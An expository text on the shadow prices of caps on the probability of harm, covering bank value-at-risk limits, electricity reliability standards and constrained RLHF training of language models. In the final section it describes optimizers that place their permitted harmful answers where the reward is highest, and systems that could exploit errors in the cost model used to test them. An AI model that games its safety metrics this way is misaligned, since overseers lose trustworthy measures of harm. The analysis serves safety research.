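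Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025), in *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, use the same normal model to show that a limit can make a trader look risk-averse. They write the limit as a cap on variance and attach a multiplier γ to it. The trader, who cares only about expected wealth, then maximizes expected wealth minus γ/2 times its variance. A trader with no limit and a risk aversion of γ would do the same. Someone who saw only the trades couldn't tell whether the caution came from the trader or from the limit, so they couldn't predict how the trader would behave if the bank lifted it.

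### An investor without a multiplier

*S-shaped Utility Maximization with VaR Constraint and Partial Information* (Zhu, Davey and Zheng, 2025) computes the multiplier for an investor who seeks risk when her wealth is below a target and avoids it when her wealth is above. She has to infer the average return of the stock she trades from its price. She starts the year with wealth of 1 and has a target of 1.5. The cap limits the probability that she ends the year with less than 0.9.

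Zhu and colleagues add λ to the utility of every outcome at or above 0.9, then find the λ that satisfies complementary slackness.

| Cap | λ | Expected utility | Chance of ending with exactly 0.9 | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.659 | −0.564 | 75% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.452 | −0.411 | 50% | 10% |
| 35% | 0.483 | −0.095 | 0% | 35% |
| No cap | 0 | −0.085 | 0% | 39.5% |

A cap above 39.5% doesn't bind. Below that, the investor uses the whole allowance, and whenever she misses the floor she loses everything.

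Whether a multiplier λ exists depends on the investor's starting wealth. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a critical level of wealth, about 0.66 when the cap is 20%. Above it, exactly one λ solves the problem. At the critical level, only one outcome meets the cap, and λ would have to be infinite to produce it. If she starts with 0.6, no plan meets the cap however high λ goes. Carpentier and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rising multiplier in their spacecraft problem had a value to converge to. For this investor, the formula for critical wealth makes it possible to check this before searching for λ.

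### Do banks use the whole allowance?

Adrian and Shin (2014) studied the value at risk that eight large US banks and securities firms disclosed from 2001 through the financial crisis in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*. A bank that keeps its equity equal to its value at risk has a constant probability of failure. When markets become more volatile, the bank has to shrink its balance sheet to follow this rule.

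The eight firms appear to have done so. During the crisis, their value at risk per dollar of assets rose by more than five standard deviations. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008 they cut leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, by more than five standard deviations, and the ratio of value at risk to equity barely changed.

Regressions on the five investment banks in the group fit the rule less well. If value at risk per dollar of assets doubles, a bank following the rule would halve its leverage, but the estimates imply a cut of only 23% to 28%. The charts also don't establish that a cap was binding, because Adrian and Shin measure each series in standard deviations from its pre-crisis average. They show that the ratio was steady, but a bank that always used a third of its allowance would produce the same picture.

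Other researchers compare banks' reported value at risk with their later losses. If a 99% figure is accurate, losses exceed it on about one day in a hundred, called an exception. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) applied this test to the six largest Canadian banks. Over 7,354 trading days, they expected 74 exceptions but found two. If daily results were normally distributed, so few exceptions would mean that reported value at risk was about 50% too high. Their own estimates of the overstatement range from 19% to 79%. A Canadian bank whose reported value at risk equaled its limit would therefore have left most of the permitted probability unused.

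Tran, Gilder and Joseph studied seven banks from 2001 to 2014 in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, and also concluded that internal models tend to overstate risk. Some of this apparent caution may come from how the models are tested, though. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) show that most banks compare value at risk with profits that include fees, commissions and intraday trading revenue. This income offsets some trading losses, so a poor risk model can pass the test.

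Banks also don't always leave part of the allowance unused. *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks* (Chen and Zheng) counted 47 exceptions in 4,340 days at the five biggest Canadian banks during the financial crisis, when 43 were expected. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng) reports an average of 0.62 exceptions a quarter at 15 large global banks between 2002 and 2012. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% figure would produce an average of 0.63. This average can combine years with almost no exceptions and a crisis with many.

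The most direct evidence comes from confidential reports in which US banks tell their supervisors each desk's limit and how much of it the desk uses. Li and colleagues examined 18 desks that trade US government bonds at ten large banks, from 2015 to March 2023. The average desk had a value at risk of $4.2 million and a limit of $12.2 million, so it used about a third of its limit.

In terms of probability, it used far less than a third. If a 99% value at risk is $4.2 million and returns are normal, a loss of $12.2 million is nearly seven standard deviations away and has a probability below one in a hundred billion. That figure is too low, because real markets produce extreme losses much more often than a normal distribution implies, but in ordinary times these desks are still far below the 1% they are allowed.

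In March 2020, when investors rushed to sell bonds at the start of the pandemic, desks' average usage of their value-at-risk limits approached 100%. On 13 March, usage ranged from 15% to 108% across desks. Banks raised some limits that month, but too late and by too little to offset the jump in measured risk.

### Why desks keep a buffer

The simplest reason desks leave part of their limit unused is that a breach costs more than the unused part would earn. Compliance staff at large banks told Li and colleagues that traders pay substantial fines for exceeding a limit. Raising a limit takes several layers of approval, and limits stayed the same on 99.5% of days.

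Regulators penalize exceptions too. In the schedule that Begley and colleagues describe, a bank's capital requirement for market risk is its value at risk times a factor. The factor is 3 if the bank had up to four exceptions in the past year, 3.4 if it had five, and 4 if it had ten or more. Even with a perfectly accurate model, a bank has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in 250 days.

This penalty is too small to explain the Canadian figures. For an accurate bank, the expected surcharge is about 2% of the capital requirement, whereas overstating value at risk by 19% raises the requirement by the same proportion. If anything, the formula gives banks a reason to report too little. According to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk and have no more exceptions than before, so frequent exceptions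 suggest under-reporting, not just riskier trading. Pérignon and colleagues attribute the Canadian overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to error. When banks added up risks across business lines, they allowed too little for diversification.

Uncertainty about tomorrow's volatility better explains why bond desks stay so far below their limits. The trader with the $439 million position is exactly at her limit when volatility is 1%. If volatility rises to 1.5%, the same position has a value at risk of $15.1 million, which is 51% over the limit. To stay within the limit even if volatility tripled to 3%, she could hold at most $144 million, which uses 33% of the limit when volatility is 1%. The average bond desk uses a similar share, though this doesn't prove that desks reason this way.

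Another limit, the leverage ratio, may bind before the value-at-risk limit. It requires large US banks to hold capital of at least 3% of their total exposure, and the biggest to hold 5%, however safe the assets. Bräuning, Scheicher and Stein (2025) describe bond dealers as facing both this ratio and internal value-at-risk limits. *Evidence That Relaxing Dealers' Risk Constraints Can Make the Treasury Market More Liquid* (Bräuning and Stein, 2025) concludes that the leverage ratio binds for some banks, because relaxing it led dealers to trade more, especially at banks with lower ratios. Li and colleagues dispute its importance, having found no significant link between a bank's distance from the minimum and its desks' trading over days or weeks. The ratio uses quarterly averages, so a few days of extra bonds hardly affect it.

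### A positive price with room to spare

The behaviour of a desk using a third of its limit suggests that it puts a price on the rest, although complementary slackness would seem to imply a price of zero. Li and colleagues find that when a desk's usage doubles, it reduces the change in its net position by about 10% over the following week and requires about 9 percentage points more profit per unit of value at risk on new trades. Profit per unit of value at risk is the price of L in the normal example, so this increase roughly measures how the shadow price rises as the desk approaches its limit. In March 2020, desks closer to their limits also sold more bonds to the Federal Reserve and accepted lower prices for them.

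In *The Effect of Primary Dealer Constraints on Intermediation in the Treasury Market*, Bräuning and Stein (2024) estimate that the shadow cost of dealers' constraints accounts for 26% to 33% of the gap between buying and selling prices, or $2.4 billion to $3 billion a year. They base this estimate on how dealers' turnover and positions respond to that gap. They also warn that a bank's target may differ from its limit, so how much of the limit a bank uses isn't enough to determine how constrained it is.

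The theory and the evidence are consistent once the problem covers more than one day. Complementary slackness applies separately to each day's limit. A bond the desk buys today may still be on its books when volatility jumps and the limit binds, so the desk counts the limit's expected shadow price on that later day against the purchase.

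## Electricity reliability standards: choosing the cap from a price

A trading desk takes its limit as given, and a shadow price follows from it. The UK government did the reverse for Great Britain's electricity supply. It started with an estimate of what power cuts cost consumers and used it to calculate a cap on how often supply could fall short.

The cap applies to the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the long-run average number of hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. Dividing the LOLE by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the probability of a shortfall in a randomly chosen hour. Great Britain's standard is three hours a year, so the cap on this probability, δ, is 0.034%.

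An average of three hours of shortfall a year could mean one three-hour shortfall every winter or a 30-hour shortfall once a decade. The SEM Committee's *Options for the I-SEM Capacity Adequacy Standard* (2015) explains for Ireland that a system that meets its standard can still have more hours of shortfall than the standard specifies in an unlucky year.

A shortfall also doesn't always cause a blackout. According to the UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013), the grid operator can first lower the voltage, ask generators for their maximum output or draw emergency power from neighbouring countries. It disconnects consumers only if these measures fail.

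### One more megawatt

Two prices determine the standard. The cost of new entry (CONE) is the annual cost of one more megawatt of capacity. The value of lost load (VoLL) is the cost to consumers of each megawatt-hour of electricity they wanted but did not get.

Suppose a planner adds one megawatt. In every hour with a shortfall, the shortfall shrinks by one megawatt, and in all other hours the extra megawatt makes no difference. With three hours of shortfall a year, it therefore saves three megawatt-hours. If EEU(k) is the expected energy unserved per year with capacity k, then

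dEEU/dk = −LOLE.

The planner wants to minimize the combined cost of capacity and power cuts,

CONE × k + VoLL × EEU(k).

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so CONE = VoLL × LOLE, or

LOLE = CONE/VoLL.

The derivation treats the new capacity as always available and its fuel cost as negligible, since it would run for so few hours.

In 2013 the government expected the cheapest new capacity to be a simple gas turbine, at £47,180 per megawatt per year. It put the value of lost load at £16,950 per megawatt-hour. Dividing the turbine's cost by the value of lost load gives 2.78 hours a year, close to the three-hour standard. Another megawatt would save consumers £84,750 a year if there were five hours of shortfall, well above its cost, but only £16,950 if there were one hour.

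A planner who pays for both power stations and power cuts would choose 2.78 hours even without a cap. For that planner, a cap of 2.78 hours binds but has a shadow price of zero, like the racing driver's cap of exactly 0.20%. The shadow price is positive only for someone who pays for the power stations but not the power cuts.

### The standard in 2026

CMS's *Capacity Market reset* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government kept the three-hour standard for the next auctions, in which it pays companies to have capacity available. The government also kept its net cost of new entry at £49,000 per megawatt per year, which is the cost after subtracting what a generator could earn in other electricity markets. Dividing that figure by the 2013 value of lost load gives 2.9 hours.

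An independent panel of experts that advises the government wants the government to review the standard. In the *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (DESNZ, 2026), the panel notes that both inputs are more than ten years old. If both costs have risen by the same proportion, their ratio hasn't changed, so age alone needn't make the standard wrong.

The panel also points to a mismatch between the inputs. Great Britain counts loss of load from the moment the operator starts taking emergency measures, but the value of lost load is the cost of actual disconnection. If only a quarter of the counted shortfall ended in disconnections and the other measures cost nothing, each counted megawatt-hour would cost about £4,240, and the rule would allow 11 hours a year.

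The system is much safer than the standard requires. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2026-27* (2026), an early forecast by the grid operator, puts the LOLE for the coming winter below 0.1 hours, less than a thirtieth of the allowance. At that level, if the last megawatt cost as much as a new gas turbine, consumers would pay more than £470,000 for each megawatt-hour of lost supply avoided, about 28 times the official value.

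This figure probably overstates what anyone decided to pay. Some of the spare capacity is wind farms and batteries that may have been built for other reasons. The government also buys most capacity about four years ahead, when it knows less about demand and which plants will be running. NESO compares scenarios and recommends the amount with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the cost of having bought too much or too little. The panel explains that this leads to an LOLE below three hours in the central forecast. NESO has also recently added a safety premium.

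Incentives may also contribute. DESNZ's panel observes that a blackout would harm NESO's reputation, while NESO pays nothing for surplus capacity, although the panel has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited this position.

### The price implied by one day in ten years

The most common reliability standard in North America allows one day of shortfall in ten years, according to ESIG (2024), a power-system planning group. ESIG says such standards influence billions of dollars of investment. *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2011) reports that utilities have for decades based their spare capacity mainly, and sometimes solely, on the one-day-in-ten-years standard.

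When a standard comes from convention, the rule can be run backwards to find the value of lost load at which it would be optimal:

implied VoLL = CONE/LOLE.

The shadow price of permitted unserved energy is the cost of new entry (CONE) divided by the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE). Another megawatt of capacity costs CONE and prevents LOLE megawatt-hours of unserved energy, so the ratio is the cost of preventing one more megawatt-hour.

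"One day in ten years" can mean either 0.1 shortfall events a year or 2.4 hours of shortfall a year, according to a Brattle Group report cited in a 2026 legal filing by the Attorney General of Washington. If an event lasts three hours on average, 0.1 events a year is only 0.3 hours of shortfall a year.

The table applies the British figure of £47,180 to several standards. The European ones are those that the UK government listed in 2013.

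| Standard | Hours a year | Probability in a random hour | Implied VoLL (£ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 8 | 0.091% | 5,900 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.046% | 11,800 |
| France, Great Britain | 3 | 0.034% | 15,700 |
| One day in ten years, as 24 hours | 2.4 | 0.027% | 19,700 |
| One day in ten years, as one three-hour event | 0.3 | 0.003% | 157,300 |

Using one cost for every system isolates the effect of the standard, though the true implied values also depend on what capacity costs in each place. Even so, the two readings of the same North American phrase imply values that differ by a factor of eight. The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements* finds that differences in definitions and accounting change the required reserve margin by more than five percentage points. On a system with peak demand of 60,000 megawatts,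 five points is 3,000 megawatts, which would cost about £142 million a year at the British price.

In Texas, the implied value rises quickly as the standard tightens. ERCOT (2023), the state's main grid operator, calculated the capital cost of adding gas turbines for each megawatt-hour of shortfall they avoid. Going from one shortfall in five years to one in ten costs $56,360 per megawatt-hour, and going from one in ten to one in fifteen costs $252,922.

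These are the slopes of two chords of the best-value curve, so the shadow price at one in ten lies between them. On these figures, a planner who judges one in ten better than both alternatives values a lost megawatt-hour at between 11 and 51 times ERCOT's $5,000 value of lost load. The comparison is rough because the figures cover only capital costs and omit the system's savings from avoiding scarcity.

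### Checking a cap against the value of the harm

The same check works for any cap on the probability of harm, if spending more would increase safety. Such a cap implies a price for preventing one harmful event, equal to the multiplier λ when reward is measured as negative cost. The cap is too loose if people think preventing the harm is worth more than this price, and too tight if they think it is worth less.

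For the trader who may lose more than $10 million on at most 1% of days, the λ of $36,200 per percentage point equals $3.6 million per bad day. Her expected gain already includes the trading losses, so $3.6 million is the further damage per bad day, such as trouble with regulators or lenders, that would justify a 1% cap. A 0.1% cap would be justified by $16 million of further damage per bad day. A bank that estimates this damage at $5 million should choose a cap between the two, fairly close to 1%.

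The comparison has to use a price that measures the harm. In 2013 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, proposed charging £6,000 per megawatt-hour for disconnections in its market rules, which would give a standard of nearly eight hours if used in the formula. But this price wasn't a second estimate of what power cuts cost consumers. The UK government explains that Ofgem chose the lower figure partly to limit the risk to companies, and partly because payments for capacity would already encourage investment.

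### Whose power cut, and how long?

Critics object that the value of lost load is too uncertain to determine a standard. The British estimate comes from a survey that asked people how much they would pay to avoid a power cut and how much they would accept in compensation for one. The compensation figure was larger, as is usual in such surveys. The government used it, reasoning that people already feel entitled to a reliable supply.

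Other countries make different choices. A study for the EU's energy regulators, described in *Security EU Electricity supply 2024* (2024), found that the choice of estimation method alone can change the value fivefold. That would turn a three-hour standard into 15 hours or 36 minutes.

The single value also averages over groups with very different values. The British survey gave £10,290 per megawatt-hour for households and £35,490 for small and medium-sized businesses. Using the household value alone would give a standard of 4.6 hours, and using the business value alone would give 1.3 hours. The official £16,950 weights the two groups by how much electricity they use, with businesses getting about 26% of the weight. It excludes large industrial users because the government assumed they could respond to prices or be paid to cut their demand.

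As one remedy, *The Challenges of Incorporating Consumer Reliability Preferences* (2024) proposes letting customers opt out of paying for some or all of their share of capacity, based on their own estimate of what an outage would cost them. The grid operator would need to be able to disconnect individual customers while keeping their neighbours supplied.

Severity is harder to deal with. The formula gives every lost megawatt-hour the same value, so losing 1,000 megawatt-hours every year counts the same as losing 100,000 once a century. The second could be far worse, because food spoils, water pumps stop and hospitals run out of fuel for their generators. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) says the value of lost load works for short outages but doesn't adequately reflect the wider harm from long ones. Long shortfalls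 may also become a greater concern in Great Britain, where NESO expects tight periods to last much longer than they do now.

For the worst harms, there may be no stated value, because many people would refuse to name a sum that would compensate them for a blackout that killed members of their family. If the planner treats the value as infinite, the formula gives a standard of zero hours, which no affordable amount of capacity can guarantee.

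Planners can answer parts of this objection. Uncertain inputs can still narrow the choice. The UK government's high and low estimates gave standards between 0.9 and 6.4 hours, so a standard of 20 hours or five minutes would need some other justification. For severity, an earlier report by the British panel (Panel of Technical Experts, 2015) recommends replacing the single value with a schedule of increasingly costly emergency actions. The panel accepts that the value depends on how long an outage lasts, how severe it is and how much warning people get.

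A planner who refuses to put a value on unmet demand still uses one implicitly. If the planner stops at three hours of expected shortfall a year, when another £47,180 a year would buy another megawatt of capacity, they have declined to pay about £15,700 to avoid a megawatt-hour of unmet demand. Calculating that price makes the decision easier to criticize, even if nobody agrees on the right figure.

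Implied prices can also reveal waste even when no one has stated a value. If an operator pays £10 million per expected death avoided at one site and £1 million at another, moving money to the second site would save more lives at the same total cost, just as the fleet gained by moving risk between vehicles.

The reply is weakest for rare catastrophes, because the implied price depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If a £1 million precaution lowers the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million, the implied value of preventing the catastrophe is £1 trillion. If it lowers the probability by one in 100,000, the implied value is £100 billion. A tenfold uncertainty in the probability therefore produces a tenfold uncertainty in the price, even when the cost is known.

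## Language models trained under a limit on harmful answers

Harmful answers from a chatbot are much easier to count than rare catastrophes. A developer can collect thousands of answers, have people or another model label them, and train the chatbot under a cap on the share of harmful answers. For the most common training method, the shadow price of that cap has a simple formula.

Developers train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. If this training goes too far, scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Developers therefore penalize departures from a reference model, usually the language model before RLHF.

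Let r(y) be the reward for answer y, and let π(y) and π_ref(y) be its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. With a cap on harm, the problem is to

maximize E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to P(harmful answer) ≤ δ.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical. A smaller β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the optimization is stronger. V(δ) here is the best value of the whole objective, including the penalty.

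### A formula for the price

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, solve a more general problem, in which the limit applies to the average of any cost score. Giving harmful answers a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0 turns their limit into a harm-probability cap. For a given λ, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian is then

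π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp([r(y) − λ·1_harm(y)]/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the reference model with its answers reweighted, so that a higher reward makes an answer more likely and the penalty λ makes a harmful one less likely. To see why it is optimal, substitute it into the Lagrangian, which becomes

L = β·ln Z + λδ − β·KL(π‖π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π, and the divergence is never negative, so L is largest when π equals π_λ.

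As with the robots moving under random disturbances, the penalty multiplies the odds of harm by a fixed factor, here e^(−λ/β). If p₀ is the harm rate without the cap, the price that lowers it to δ is

λ = β[logit(p₀) − logit(δ)], where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

If p₀ is below δ, the cap doesn't bind and λ is zero.

A language model already samples its answers at random, so closing a duality gap requires no extra randomization. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that there is no gap for a limit on expected cost, assuming Slater's condition.

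Suppose β is 0.1 and, without a cap, the model would give harmful answers with probability p₀ = 5%. The last column shows how much a cap of δ lowers the objective. This reduction equals β times the divergence between a δ chance of harm and a p₀ chance.

| Cap δ | λ | Loss caused by the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.0046 |
| 0.01% | 0.63 | 0.0051 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0051 |

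Each tenfold tightening of the cap adds about 0.23 to the shadow price, and at a cap of zero there is no finite shadow price. The total loss can still be very small when the shadow price is very high. Removing every harmful answer lowers the objective by only 0.0051 units, because the model just moves 5% of its probability to answers it was already likely to give.

The price needed to hold the harm rate at the cap also depends on which prompts people send. If a developer sets λ at 0.40 and then releases the model to users whose prompts would lead to harm 10% of the time instead of 5%, the harm rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.21%.

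The formula is exact for a single prompt, or for many prompts with the same p₀. When p₀ varies, the price of a cap on the overall harm rate is higher than the average p₀ implies. For example, if a tenth of prompts would lead to harm half the time and the rest never would, the average is still 5%. But meeting a 0.1% cap then requires reducing the harm rate on the dangerous prompts to 1%, and λ is 0.46 instead of 0.40.

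### What stronger optimization does to the price

As β shrinks, p₀ changes too, because the model concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards. The odds of harm without a cap are the total weight of the harmful answers, each weighted by π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), divided by the total weight of the safe ones. With finitely many answers, the best answer of each kind eventually dominates its total. If H is the highest reward for a harmful answer and S the highest for a safe one, β·logit(p₀) tends to H − S. The other term, β·logit(δ), tends to zero. So

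λ → H − S if the best harmful answer earns more, and λ → 0 otherwise.

Suppose people ask an assistant about their taxes, and an answer counts as harmful if it recommends something illegal. If the best illegal answer scores 9 and the best legal one scores 7, λ tends to 2. A more able model might find a legal answer that scores 8.5, and λ would then tend to 0.5. If it also found an illegal scheme that scores 12, λ would tend to 3.5. Greater ability can raise either top score, and the shadow price depends on the gap between them. The shadow price in the doping test could also fall as ability rose.

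The shadow price can approach this limit from above or below. In the next table, the model has two possible answers, a safe one and a harmful one that has a reward 0.3 higher. The cap is 0.1%. The reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time in one case and 0.05% of the time in the other.

| β | Harm rate without cap (reference 1%) | λ | Harm rate without cap (reference 0.05%) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
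| 1 | 1.3% | 2.61 | 0.07% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.53 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.32 | nearly 100% | 0.29 |
| near 0 | nearly 100% | 0.30 | nearly 100% | 0.30 |

When the reference model is more harmful than the cap allows, the shadow price λ falls as optimization gets stronger, even though the uncapped model becomes almost certain to cause harm. This is because most of λ at large β comes from the penalty for departing from the reference model, and that part disappears as β shrinks. When the reference model is safer than the cap requires, λ starts at zero and rises as optimization gets stronger.

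The unitless ratio λ/β is the logarithm of the factor by which the cap reduces the odds of harm. For the 1% reference model, it rises from 2.6 at β = 1 to 32 at β = 0.01, while λ falls from 2.61 to 0.32. The ratio measures how far the cap moves the model away from what it would otherwise do, while λ measures how much reward would increase if slightly more harm were permitted.

When one cap covers many prompts, a strong optimizer gives harmful answers where they raise its objective the most, just as the doping laboratory accuses the riders with the highest likelihood ratios. With a million prompts and a 0.1% cap, it gives harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts with the largest gaps between H and S, provided at least 1,000 gaps are positive. The shadow price approaches the gap at the cutoff. Those 1,000 prompts may come from the people who most want a harmful answer, so the average rate of harmful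 answers can be a poor guide to the damage.

### Limits on an average cost

Researchers used chance constraints in reinforcement learning before anyone applied them to chatbots. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues developed methods for training under these constraints in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2018). The first widely used constrained method for language models limits an average rather than a probability.

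Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced that method, Safe RLHF, in 2023. People judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. A reward model learns from the helpfulness judgments and a cost model from the harmfulness judgments, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. The developer then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, using dual ascent to adjust λ. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, started λ at 1.0 when they trained a model this way. That figure is a shadow price per point of cost score, and the 0.40 in the example above is a shadow price per unit of probability, so the two can't be compared.

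Like the limit on expected crash damage, this limit on average cost doesn't control how often harm occurs. If 10% of answers have a cost of 9 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is zero. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers relaxed a limit on the cost of the model's outputs into a limit on the average cost to make training feasible.

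Adjusting λ during training also requires a lot of computation and often makes the training unstable, according to Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They first find λ by minimizing the dual objective, a smooth convex function with a closed form, and then train the language model once with λ fixed. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that stability matters because developers deploy the model from the last round of training. If λ and the model oscillate, that model may break the limit even if the average over all rounds meets it.

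LARA, a 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, applies the limit without retraining the language model. It draws several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts and uses them to find λ by binary search. When a user sends a prompt, the system can generate N answers and return the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. If λ is positive, the reweighted policy's average cost equals the limit. But picking the best of N answers only approximates that policy, and the calibration prompts may differ from the ones users send.

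### A margin for new prompts

A model that exactly meets its limit on the training prompts has roughly even odds of exceeding it on new ones, even if the training has not overfitted. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) therefore add a margin in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model to keep its average harm score plus a multiple of the standard deviation within the limit. It then uses held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average harm score, and returns no model if the bound exceeds the limit.

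In 30 trials with a small language model and a 90% confidence level, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit on harmful answers when tested on a large held-out dataset. The trials drew on resampled data, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent trials would be. Independent trials with no failures would rule out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that the guarantee allows.

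A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits on average cost, with one trial at each. On held-out data, both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12. One trial per limit is too few to estimate how often either method fails, but Safe RLHF's two misses show that training against a limit doesn't ensure that the model meets it on new prompts.

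The limits are hard to interpret. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons of which answer is more harmful, and adding 5 to every cost would leave those comparisons unchanged. Safe RLHF sets the zero point with separate labels of harmful and harmless, but the HC-RLHF experiments left that step out, so an average cost of −9 doesn't correspond to any known rate of harmful answers. The 90% is the confidence that the average cost is within the limit, not the probability that an answer is harmful or harmless.

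HC-RLHF's models were both safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF's. When both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher in 70% of cases for one language model and 92% for another. A tighter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, because V never falls as a cap loosens, so the gain in helpfulness must come from something else, such as a better training algorithm. The gain also suggests that Safe RLHF's models were some way below the best-value curve. The multiplier from a run that ends below the curve needn't equal the curve's slope.

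The same approach would work for a cap on probability. As a rough estimate of the margin needed, suppose a developer wants 90% confidence that at most 0.1% of answers are harmful, and tests 4,000 answers, the size of HC-RLHF's safety dataset. The model passes only if at most one answer is harmful. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true harm rate must be about 0.013%, roughly an eighth of the cap. In the example with β = 0.1 and p₀ = 5%, the developer would have to raise λ from 0.40 to 0.60, but the objective would fall by only another 0.0004. A cautious developer might therefore stay far below the cap with almost no further loss in the objective.

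A developer may still be able to use a model that fails such a test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) rejects some of an existing model's outputs so that an otherwise unsafe model can meet a limit on expected risk. A high-confidence test is more conservative and protects better against bad outcomes, but it can't repair the model it tests.

### Choosing among 16 answers

Kim and colleagues cap the probability of harm directly. They trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters using Safe RLHF's method and had it generate 16 answers to each prompt. A smaller model classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. From 688,908 labelled test cases, the system estimates how often an answer classified as harmless is actually harmful, deliberately overestimating to allow for overfitting. If the estimate is within the cap and at least one answer is classified as harmless, the system returns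 one such answer. Otherwise, it refuses to answer.

The objective in this final choice penalizes refusals and treats all 16 answers as equally good, so the shadow price of the cap would be the number of refusals avoided per extra harmful answer. The method doesn't need to compute this price. Because it doesn't compare rewards at this stage, it can't exceed the cap to gain more reward from a particularly useful harmful answer.

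On validation data, the share of unsafe answers was below every threshold tested, so the system left some of its allowance unused. For the tightest thresholds, this is weak evidence if the check used only the 800 prompts in the reported inference run. A system with a true harm rate of 0.3% would have a 9% chance of giving no harmful answers to 800 prompts. The test used a larger cost model to classify answers as harmful. That model had also guided the language model's training, so the system could exploit any errors in it without the test detecting this.

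The estimate also depends on how common harmful answers are before classification, which the user has to specify. If they are twice as common as the user assumed, the true harm rate among answers classified as harmless is about twice the estimate.

More test data would help, but the paper's upper bound on how many test cases are needed is very loose for language. The bound scales as the permitted classification error to the power −2n, where n is the number of input dimensions. With only ten dimensions, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about a million. The number actually needed may be far smaller.

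### Fine-tuning without losing safety

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a new task, which can make it less safe. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to prevent this. They start with 5,000 prompts paired with safe answers. The constraint allows fine-tuning to lower the log-probability of the safe answer by more than 0.1 for at most 5% of these pairs.

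The method computes a new λ at every training step. If an ordinary step would keep the model within the constraint, λ is zero; otherwise, it is just large enough to correct the step. At a constrained optimum, λ equals the usual multiplier, but during training it measures the conflict between the next step and the constraint.

To test the method, they fine-tuned three language models on 1,000 examples, half of them deliberately harmful. They then gave each model 700 harmful prompts that were not in its training examples and used a classifier to flag harmful answers. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, when the other half of the examples were school mathematics problems. SafeGrad is a rival method that removes conflicts between task updates and safety.

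| | Answers flagged as harmful | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| No safeguard | 63.7% | 63.3% |

Moving from the chance constraint to SafeGrad gains about 2 percentage points of accuracy for each extra point of flagged answers, while moving from SafeGrad to no safeguard gains about 0.6. These are rough estimates of the shadow price, since accuracy varied by several points between runs and a better method might be more accurate at any harm rate, but they show it falling as more harm becomes acceptable.

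The 5% cap limits deterioration from the starting point rather than the total share of harmful answers, since the classifier flagged 36% of answers. The constraint therefore preserves a bad starting point. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safety training before fine-tuning had raised the flagged share from 55% to 79%, and the constrained model stayed between 78% and 79%.

Changing the cap also had little effect. On a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, Entesari and Fazlyab varied the cap from 1% to 20%. The flagged share stayed between 30% and 32%, and accuracy between 92% and 93%. The cap may have a low shadow price on an easy task, but the way they smooth the constraint could also explain the result. They replace the jump in the indicator with a ramp that is never below the indicator. With their settings, the ramp equals ten times the fall in the safe answer's log-probability,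 or zero if the log-probability rises. A 5% cap therefore limits the average fall, counting rises as zero, to 0.005.

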